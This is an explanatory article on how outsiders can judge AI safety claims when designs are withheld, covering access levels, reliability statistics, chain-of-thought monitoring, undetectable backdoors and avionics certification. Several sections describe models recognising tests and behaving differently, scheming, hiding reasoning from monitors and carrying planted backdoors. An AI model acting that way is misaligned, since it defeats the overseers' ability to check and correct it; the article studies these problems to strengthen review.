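# Independent Review of AI Safety Claims When System Designs Are Withheld

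## What developers withhold and what reviewers must judge

In an independent review of AI safety claims, people outside an AI company judge the company's claims that its systems are safe. This resembles financial auditing or crash testing, but the companies building the most capable AI systems keep much of the engineering secret. Outsiders can usually talk to a chatbot, but often they cannot find out how large it is, what text its makers trained it on or how its parts connect. Independent review is new in AI, though reviewers of avionics, railway and medical device software have worked with confidential designs for much longer.

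The *developer* builds the system and makes the safety claim. The *reviewer*, a person or body outside the development team, judges that claim. The *relying party*, such as an insurer pricing a policy or someone asking a chatbot a medical question, has to act on the reviewer's verdict without seeing the evidence.

Arguments about secrecy often confuse two situations. A developer may hide the design from the public but show it to a reviewer, who can then check it, and the relying party must decide how far to trust the reviewer. Or the developer may hide the design from the reviewer as well, who then knows little more about the inside of the system than a customer does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut passages from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), a practice known as *redaction*, but gave all of them to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models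 can do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on five passages that the public could not read. Such access is still unusual. Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

### Terms

*Design* covers how a system is built: the structure of its neural network, the training method and data, the computing power, the safeguards and the surrounding software. For example, a chatbot's design might include a separate filter that every question passes through before the model receives it. A *safety claim* is a statement that a system will not cause a named harm under stated conditions. A developer might claim that the chatbot will not give a user without chemistry training a workable recipe for nerve gas, even if the user tries to trick it.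 A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the chatbot, it might combine test results for the filter, a log of attacks by hired experts, and an argument that any attacks the experts missed would be rare.

Engineers divide the checking into verification and validation. *Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, for example that the computer controlling a train's brakes engages them within the half second the specification demands. *Validation* checks that a system which meets its specification does what is needed in real use, for example that half a second is soon enough on a wet downhill track. When people outside the development team's control do both jobs, as when a railway hires a separate firm to test the brake computer, the work is called *independent verification and validation* (IV&V).

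How much a reviewer can check depends on access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three depths. With *black-box* access, the reviewer sends the model questions and reads its answers. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the scores the model gives each possible next word. A confidential document about the training would also count. *White-box* access covers everything, including the architecture, the training data, the development records and the *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour. A reviewer with white-box access could run the model on a private machine and trace how it arrived at an answer. Brundage and colleagues tie depth of access to *assurance levels*, which are grades of how much confidence a review supports.

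### What developers keep back

In March 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-4 with a long document that covered what the model could do but said very little about how the company had made it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, which OpenAI had trained to predict text and then adjusted using human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, the model's size, the hardware, the training compute (the computing power spent on training), the construction of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons. Although it withheld this information from the public, it planned to show further details to outside parties.

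The best ongoing measure of disclosure is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). It gives each company a point for each of 100 items of information that the company adequately discloses. In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 the year before. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the scores, reports that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how their models were used and what effects they had after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. This matters to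 reviewers because a model that has already seen the answers can pass a test without having the ability the test measures.

Some of the 17-point fall reflects stricter scoring, because the Index rewrote its items in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. Some of it reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

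Developers who publish a model's weights often disclose little about how they trained it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 downloadable models, or groups of models, against 24 of the Index's items, all about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The 27 entries whose developers had released weights and little else averaged 5.19 out of 24. The 14 whose developers had also released substantial training code and data, or the information needed to reproduce them, averaged 16.07. Newer releases were often worse documented than older ones. In 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases of the same family, the score fell eleven times and rose six. The score for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell from 6 to 3. Anyone who downloads a poorly documented model can work out its architecture from the files but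 may still not know what data it was trained on.

By 2026 the strongest models were not available to the public in any form. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model which appeared to outperform Mythos, its top model at the time. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer measured gains in ability. Three months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in internal tests. The sources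 are unnamed, so readers cannot weigh their accounts of the danger. But an Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the models' existence is not in doubt.

A relying party lacks even black-box access to these systems. Under its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic itself determines whether an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that one does, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

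### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

The most obvious reason to withhold a system's design is to protect trade secrets. A training recipe can be expensive to discover and easy to copy, and Anthropic's policy lists intellectual property among the grounds for redacting a risk report, along with legal duties, public safety and personal privacy. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside auditing, accept that many details are legitimately confidential. But they argue that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who are hired to probe a company's defences. On that view, trade secrets are a good reason to withhold details from the public but not from a reviewer under contract. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that redaction can limit public scrutiny, and counts a report as significantly redacted when a reader of the public version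 "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions."

Security is a harder objection to answer because it applies to reviewers as well. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, list seven risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, stolen login credentials and access that outlasts the review. A hostile state that cannot break into a large developer might find a small evaluation group easier to breach. Yet the researchers also say that when developers respond by denying access, evaluators lack the information they need for an effective assessment. They recommend narrow, time-limited access with safeguards on both sides.

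Of the reasons for withholding information, the risk of misuse depends most on the detail in question. Anthropic wrote that it had cut text from its pilot report where publication would directly increase that risk. A list of questions that get past a weapons filter clearly belongs in that category, but it is less clear that a parameter count does. The concern also does not apply to a reviewer bound by confidentiality, which is one reason developers increasingly prefer private disclosure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) makes the standard objection to this preference, which is that private disclosures alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible.

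OpenAI's appeal to the competitive landscape partly repeats the trade-secret argument, but it also has a safety version, in which publishing a method lets a less careful rival catch up. Critics can point to IBM, which scored 95 on the Index, the highest score in the Index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much a company prioritizes it. But IBM is an imperfect counterexample, because it sells mainly to other businesses and is not racing to build the most capable model, so it has less to give away.

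### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can turn this record into a short argument:

1. Whether a safety claim is true depends on facts about the design.
2. Outsiders cannot check those facts.
3. So outsiders cannot credibly evaluate the claim.

Premise 1 fails for some claims. A hospital that runs a model on a computer with no network connection knows that the model cannot send patient records over the internet, whatever its architecture. A reviewer needs only the questions and answers to judge a claim about how a chatbot answers a fixed list of questions. The premise can therefore fail when someone other than the developer controls a barrier, or when behavioural tests can sample the conditions a claim covers well. Neither barriers nor tests help much with claims about what happens inside the system or what it would do in untested conditions, where two models with identical test results can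 behave differently.

Whether Premise 2 holds depends on who the outsiders are. Once a developer opens its files to a reviewer, the premise no longer holds for the reviewer but still holds for the relying party, who must then judge whether the reviewer is competent, independent and free to report bad news. Some evidence could reach the relying party more directly. Cryptographers can prove that a hidden object has a certain property without revealing the object, and a developer could in principle use the same methods to prove facts about a secret model. Employees can also disclose information, as they did to Mills, although the relying party can check little of what an anonymous witness says.

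The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. It also requires that nobody can judge a fact without inspecting it directly, yet geologists date rocks that no one saw form. To judge how strong the indirect evidence about a design is, a reviewer has to work out which errors it would have exposed and which it would have left hidden.

### A running example

Consider a fictional developer whose model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Researchers call this text the model's *chain of thought*. The developer claims that the written reasoning reveals the model's plans, so that people or software reading it would notice a harmful plan. It offers thousands of transcripts as evidence and keeps the architecture secret. The claim needs three premises:

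- P1: the reasoning that matters appears in the text.
- P2: readers would notice harm in it.
- P3: the model tested is the model in use.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which reading a model's reasoning can fail. The text may lack the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, it may contain that information in a form readers cannot easily understand, or it may be clear and readers may still draw the wrong conclusion. The first failure breaks P1, and the other two break P2. A reviewer can examine P2 without knowing the design, for example by mixing transcripts of known harmful plans with ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful plans readers catch.

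P3 concerns whether the system stays the same over time. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The fictional developer could replace the network behind its product under the same product name without users knowing.

P1 depends on the hidden architecture. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of *L* layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, government and non-profits, explains how this limits unwritten reasoning if the network is a Transformer. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from a high layer can reach a low layer only if the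 model writes a token and reads it back in. A chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous one can therefore run for roughly *L* steps without any writing. Over *T* written tokens it can grow to roughly *L* × *T* steps, but only by passing through the text repeatedly. If *L* is 100 and a plot takes 5,000 dependent steps, the reasoning has to pass through the text about fifty times.

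Suppose the fictional developer has added one connection, which feeds the numbers at the top of the stack straight back to the bottom. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers have begun to explore such *latent reasoning* designs. The model can then carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing any of it down, while still producing plausible text. The customer sees the same chat window with or without the connection. A harmless transcript is good evidence of a harmless plan only if the model had to write out the plan in the transcript. A diagram of the network would show whether the connection exists far more directly than another thousand transcripts would.

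Knowing that the network is an ordinary Transformer is not enough to establish P1. The model might use words in a sense that readers cannot decode, or write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, and recent models can do more without writing anything down. For this reason, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for methods to measure a model's dangerous capabilities when it cannot write out its reasoning.

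Training also matters, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave things out. Anthropic reported an accident of this kind in its *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026). An error had let the software that assigns rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company did not know whether this had significantly changed how the model reasons. A reviewer who saw only the model's answers would have had no particular reason to suspect the error.

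In the same document, Anthropic defends a weaker form of P1. It grants that the model may leave important information out of its written reasoning, but argues that the model must then process that information within a single pass through the network, which limits how cleverly it can use it. As partial evidence, Anthropic states that the model can handle much longer mathematical problems when it can write out its reasoning. In a footnote to that sentence, Anthropic says only that it has removed some content to protect intellectual property.

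A reviewer with the full text could judge whether the missing passage matters. Under a policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish their disagreements and say whether the redactions are relevant to those disagreements, but they must keep details such as the model's architecture, cost and size confidential. If the fictional developer set the same terms, a relying party could learn that a reviewer accepted P1 without learning whether the network has the connection P1 depends on.

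## What testing can show without knowledge of the design

A reviewer who knows nothing about a system's design can still use the system many times and count the failures. If none occur, the reviewer has some evidence that failures are rare, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and no use affects another, it gets through *n* uses without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The reviewer needs enough tests that a system with failure rate *p* would have only a 1% chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.01 gives *n* = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *p*), which is very close to 4.6/*p* when *p* is small. If the system passes that many tests without a failure, the reviewer can claim with 99% confidence that its failure rate is below *p*. For 95% confidence, the number is about 3/*p*.

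To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the reviewer needs about 46,000 uses without a failure. Software can put that many questions to a chatbot fairly quickly, but a popular chatbot may need a far lower failure rate. If it answers 100 million questions a day, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 still means almost 10,000 failures a day. Supporting a claim of less than one failure a day would take about 460 million answers without a failure. By the same formula, a flight-control computer that may fail at most once per billion hours would have to run for 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without failing.

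A person or program also has to grade every answer. If the grader misses half of the failures, the reviewer needs twice as many tests. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will expose it. Running 46,000 day-long tasks one after another would take 126 years. Many copies of the model can share the work, but the reviewer must still pay for each run and check it.

### Two papers from 1993

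The aircraft figure prompted two papers in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a target ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. Such software would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so a tester with one unit would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units the wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

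Researchers have asked whether a record of repairs could replace some of the testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Some AI safeguards are similar. A filter that acts only on questions about nerve gas may receive few of them in a month, but a reviewer can send it thousands in a day.

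Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering other kinds of evidence, such as a developer's record on earlier products. They found that combining several kinds justified somewhat stronger claims, but none close to ultra-high dependability. They thought better mathematics would not help much, because the problem was "the paucity of evidence". Even if engineers did build software that reliable, nobody would know until people had used it for a very long time.

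One response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk. Civil aviation graded the development work instead of requiring a measured failure rate.

Testing can support a safety claim when the reliability target is modest, as it did for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the case. The reactor's designers first required that its shutdown software fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware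 system backed up the software. Regulators accepted the revised figure on other evidence, and extensive realistic testing later supported it with high confidence.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so testers can now simulate far more use. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that as test runs grow, doubts about the test equipment and the grading begin to matter more than the number of tests. They also stress that they never set a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000. The claims a reviewer can support depend on the system and the evidence available about it.

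### Adding what the reviewer already knows

The 4.6/*p* formula leaves out everything the reviewer knew before testing. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge by starting from a *prior*, a set of probabilities that express the reviewer's beliefs, and updating them as results come in. But experts can rarely state a complete prior. They may be able to say that they are 99% sure the failure rate is below 5 in 10,000, but not how likely each possible rate is.

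*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only one statement of confidence, such as 99% confidence that the system fails at most 5 times in 10,000. It then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement. Before any tests, this prior gives a 99% chance that the failure rate is exactly 5 in 10,000 and a 1% chance that the system fails every time. The average is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 105 failures in 10,000, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the system always fails.

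A single success rules out a system that always fails. The worst case is then a system that fails often enough to matter but has passed every test so far, and each further success makes that worst case less bad. The table gives the failure rates that Bishop and colleagues calculated for experts with different degrees of confidence in the same claimed rate of 5 in 10,000.

| Failure-free tests | Expert 90% sure | Expert 95% sure | Expert 99% sure |
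|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,005 in 10,000 | 505 in 10,000 | 105 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 42 in 10,000 | 23 in 10,000 | 8.5 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 8.9 in 10,000 | 6.9 in 10,000 | 5.4 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 in 10,000 | 5.2 in 10,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |

By comparison, a reviewer with no prior evidence would need about 9,200 failure-free tests to claim a rate below 5 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. But the figures in the table never fall below 5, however long the testing goes on. To support a lower figure, the expert must say more about the prior. One option is to state how likely the failure rate is to lie below some smaller figure, though Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating such small probabilities. Another is to assign some probability to the system having no faults. That belief could rest, they suggest, on a very simple function, a simple design and a formal proof that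 the program is correct, but a large language model has none of these.

The savings depend on the prior, which itself needs evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists evidence that can justify a prior: long successful operation elsewhere, components that engineers have already analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process, including the team's expertise. AI developers withhold most of this information. A reviewer who adopts the developer's confidence instead is using the claim under review as evidence for itself.

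*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example of how much a weak prior can raise the estimated risk. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models crash on at most 1 flight in 10 million, but the other 10% crash on 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Making the good models ten times safer would hardly change that figure. A separate argument that even the bad models crash less often than 1 in 100 would lower it much more. For an AI system, this favours evidence about barriers outside the AI model, which may still work if the main safety claim is wrong.

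Test results also need to distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor in a self-driving car that can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. If the log records failures without their type, an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Reviewers face a similar problem when an AI developer publishes a single score that combines needless refusals and harmful answers.

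### When tests do not resemble real use

The formula assumes that tests resemble real use and that the system does not change. The first assumption requires the reviewer to choose each test with the probability that it would arise in use, but AI developers disclose little about how people use their models. Attackers also choose their questions deliberately. Someone who finds a phrase that defeats a filter will use it again and may share it, so a failure that was rare in the tests can quickly become common in use.

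Unlike brakes and reactors, language models pose an added problem because they can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, some from safety tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest release in each commercial family did best.

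Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted. But they cite 2025 evidence that models do consider it. The evaluation group Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, but warns that they may have noticed without writing it down.

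A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one team changed how often models acted covertly by adding thoughts about being tested to their written reasoning or removing them. Another team made similar changes in models with downloadable weights and found at most small effects on their answers. The effect probably varies from model to model, so a reviewer cannot assume that the model under review is unaffected.

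Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *p* in real use, behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. Its failure rate under test is then *p*/10, and the reviewer needs 460,000 clean results instead of 46,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results is enough. Present models do not recognise every test, so testing still provides some evidence. A model that behaved well at the slightest suspicion of a test would also behave well in many real conversations that look like tests.

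A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and reviewers with access to its internals may be able to correct for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to act differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A reviewer who can only send the model questions cannot do this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

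### When the system changes

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same during and after the tests. At 1,000 tests a day, 46,000 tests take more than six weeks, during which a developer may update the product several times. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing again after significant changes, such as giving a model web search or letting it read longer documents. The institute adds that outsiders can change what a model can do by inventing better tools for it, even if the developer changes nothing.

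After an update, a cautious reviewer has to start testing again from zero. The reviewer can carry over earlier results only with a reason to think the update did no harm, which requires knowing what changed. The developer's intent to improve the system is not enough, since Littlewood and Strigini described evidence from large conventional programs that, after a long history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it.

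The uses may also affect one another. An agent that remembers earlier work can repeat an error or build on it, so a thousand tasks in one long session are not a thousand independent tests. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can significantly affect what an assessor may conclude.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Testing can miss failures that are rare or that don't appear because the model behaves differently under test. It can also miss failures that someone has hidden deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, as when a bank's model approves or rejects loans. A dishonest trainer can make a copy of any classifier that contains a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone with a secret key can trigger. However cleverly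 a reviewer searches, they cannot feasibly find an input on which the copy and the original differ, even if they can test both.

The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. This is equivalent to assuming that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but banks and software companies rely on it, so a reviewer cannot reasonably hope that it is false.

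For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a reviewer who has the weights and the training data. The proof relies on further assumptions, including that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Even white-box access therefore doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find a backdoor, and the reviewer may also need evidence about who trained the model and how.

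The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible but gives no reason to think they are common. Someone has to plant the backdoor on purpose, so the theorem matters most where the reviewer has to consider a dishonest developer or a disloyal employee. Brundage and colleagues say that only their highest assurance level would allow a reviewer to rule out significant deception by the developer, and they consider that level beyond present technology.

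### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reviewer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a poison, the reviewer may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the question. The difference matters if someone could steal the model and run it without the filter. A reviewer with the weights can also mount stronger attacks, retrain the model to see which abilities its safety training has hidden, and look for the causes of a failure. Casper and colleagues also want reviewers to see documents such as the training methods and the developer's own test results, because these show where to look.

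Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that outside testers cannot cover every setting because a model may behave differently in each product that uses it, whereas a reviewer who inspects the model's internal activity could find a harmful ability wherever the model is used. This may overstate what such inspection can do, since they acknowledge that even developers have limited insight into how their models work. They also propose looking for backdoors by measuring how sensitive a model's outputs are to small changes. That may catch clumsy backdoors, but the stronger result of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that in some networks no efficient method would detect a backdoor.

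Defenders of black-box testing can reply that refuting a claim takes far less evidence than supporting it. If a developer claims that a chatbot will never give out a recipe for nerve gas, one working recipe from the chatbot refutes the claim. Claims about rates are almost as easy to refute. Suppose the developer claims at most 1 failure in 10,000 uses, and a reviewer finds 3 failures in 1,000 representative tests. If the claim were true, the chance of 3 or more failures would be about 1 in 6,500. Supporting the same claim takes 46,000 tests without a failure.

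Black-box tests can also reveal dangerous abilities. If a model breaks into a practice computer network, it has that ability, whether or not it recognised the test. Its behaviour in real use is harder to predict because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave worse in a simulation if it has realised that nothing there has consequences. Tlaie and Farrell grant that black-box assessments have produced promising results in identifying risks.

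Failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence than finding one. The AI Security Institute uses carefully worded prompts, extra training and added software tools to draw out what a model can do, but says it still has a long way to go before it can claim to come close to what a determined attacker could achieve. It describes independent tests as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses, and considers the science too young for them to certify that a system is safe. These limits are a reason to look for evidence about the design before accepting a safety claim, though black-box tests can still be used to reject one.

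### Testing the fictional developer's claim

In the running example, the developer claims that anyone who reads its model's written reasoning would notice a harmful plan. A reviewer can try to refute P1, that the text contains the reasoning that matters, by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the text omitted something that mattered. The reviewer can also measure how hard a problem the model solves without writing anything first. A high score would count against P1, but a low one might only mean that the model was not trying. Thousands of honest transcripts would not establish P1, because a model with the hidden feedback connection could produce them too.

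Testing is best suited to P2, the claim that readers would notice harm in the text. If readers catch all 460 transcripts that contain a known harmful plan, the reviewer can conclude with 99% confidence that readers miss fewer than 1 in 100 plans of that kind. This result applies to real plans only if the model would write them as openly as the ones in the test.

To test P3, the claim that the model tested is the model in use, the reviewer can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. A clear difference would refute P3. Matching answers would make an ordinary swap less likely, but they could not rule out a replacement built to behave identically under test. To rule that out, the reviewer would need access to the developer's servers or a cryptographic proof that the two models match.

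## How avionics reviewers use design evidence

Some flight software has to be more reliable than any test could confirm, so aviation authorities also examine how the developer wrote and checked it. They do this without making the design public. The source code of an airliner's flight computer is usually a trade secret, but the developer must show it to the authority on request.

The main standard for this work is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software meets their safety rules. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer may propose a different method, but a developer who chooses DO-178C must follow all the parts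 that apply.

### Levels, objectives and records

Engineers first work out the worst that could happen if the software failed. The answer sets the *software level*, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
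| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | A much smaller safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result that the developer must achieve and document, such as source code that agrees with the requirements. An independent check is made by someone other than the item's author, though the checker may work at the same company. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B but twelve more independent checks.

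The developer begins with a *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification*, which states the software level, the methods the project will use and the records it will produce. The authority can object to the plan before anyone writes code, so the developer can't easily choose the success criteria after seeing the results.

Next, the developer breaks each requirement for the aircraft system into high-level software requirements, and those into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. *Traceability* means documented links connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can follow these links from a requirement to see whether it was implemented, or from a line of code to see whether any requirement called for it.

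The developer writes tests from the requirements and then measures *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code those tests ran. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests never reach some piece of code, the developer has to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

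At the end, the developer writes a *Software Accomplishment Summary*, which compares the finished work with the plan and lists any remaining known problems. A *Software Configuration Index* identifies the exact version of everything in the finished product.

### One requirement from hazard to test result

An invented example involves thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. If one opened in flight, the pilots could lose control, so the software that unlocks it is Level A. One requirement is that the software unlock the reverser only when both main wheels carry weight and the aircraft is less than 10 feet above the ground. The programmer implements this as a single decision with three conditions: left wheel loaded, right wheel loaded and height below 10 feet.

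Four tests are enough for Level A coverage of that decision. In one, all three conditions are true and the reverser should unlock. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the reverser should stay locked. Suppose the programmer wrote "left or right" instead of "left and right" by mistake. Two tests, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, would satisfy Level B's coverage rule but miss the mistake. The Level A test in which only the left wheel is unloaded would expose it. The developer would then correct the code, repeat the tests and file the results with links back to the requirement.

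Now suppose a programmer also added a shortcut for mechanics. If a 32-bit maintenance code matches one particular number, the software unlocks the reverser regardless of the wheel and altimeter readings. Nobody wrote a requirement for this, so nobody wrote a test, and all four tests still pass. An outsider trying random maintenance codes would need about 20 billion attempts for a 99% chance of finding the right one. A reviewer with the design records could find the shortcut by checking which requirement that line of code implements. The coverage report would also show that no test had run the line.

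These records are less help if the requirement itself is wrong. In a crosswind landing, an aircraft may touch down on one wheel and take a moment to settle on the other. The reverser would stay locked until then, even though the pilots needed it. The code and the tests would match the requirement and repeat its mistake. DO-178C is mostly about checking software against its requirements, so engineers have to catch this kind of error in a separate safety assessment of the whole system.

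### What the authority inspects, keeps and publishes

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) described four reviews during a project. In the planning review, the team checks whether following the developer's plans would satisfy every objective. The development review happens once at least half of the requirements, design and code are ready, and the team inspects all three along with the developer's problem reports. The verification review happens once at least half of the testing data is ready, and the team also inspects the test procedures and results. The final review follows the last build of the software and focuses on unresolved problems, the configuration index and the accomplishment summary.

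The team receives the plans at least ten working days before a visit. Reviewers can work remotely, but at the developer's premises they can also question the engineers and see the tools and test equipment. If the developer doesn't show that it has met an objective, the reviewers record a *finding*. They record a possible improvement as an *observation*, which the developer does not have to act on. They also list each document they read, with its version and date, so that someone can later reconstruct how they reached their conclusions.

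Reviewers check a sample of the design evidence. The FAA called sampling the primary way to assess compliance, and gave the example of following requirements through the design and code to the test results. A sample has the same statistical limits as a series of tests. If 1 requirement in 100 has a broken link to its design, code or test results, a random sample of 50 requirements has a 39% chance of including one with a broken link, and reviewers would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance. They can improve the odds by choosing the parts that look most suspicious. The developer must check all the links, so reviewers sample partly to decide whether they can trust the developer's checks.

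The FAA later made the number of reviews more flexible. *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) removed part of the chapter on reviews, and *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced the description of four stages with a reference to the scope and number of reviews, "if any". Officials consider factors such as the software level, the developer's experience and how unusual the design is. An optional worksheet gives points for factors such as past projects, openness and familiar technology, and a high total is a reason for the authority to be less involved. A newcomer with a novel Level A design would therefore get the closest attention.

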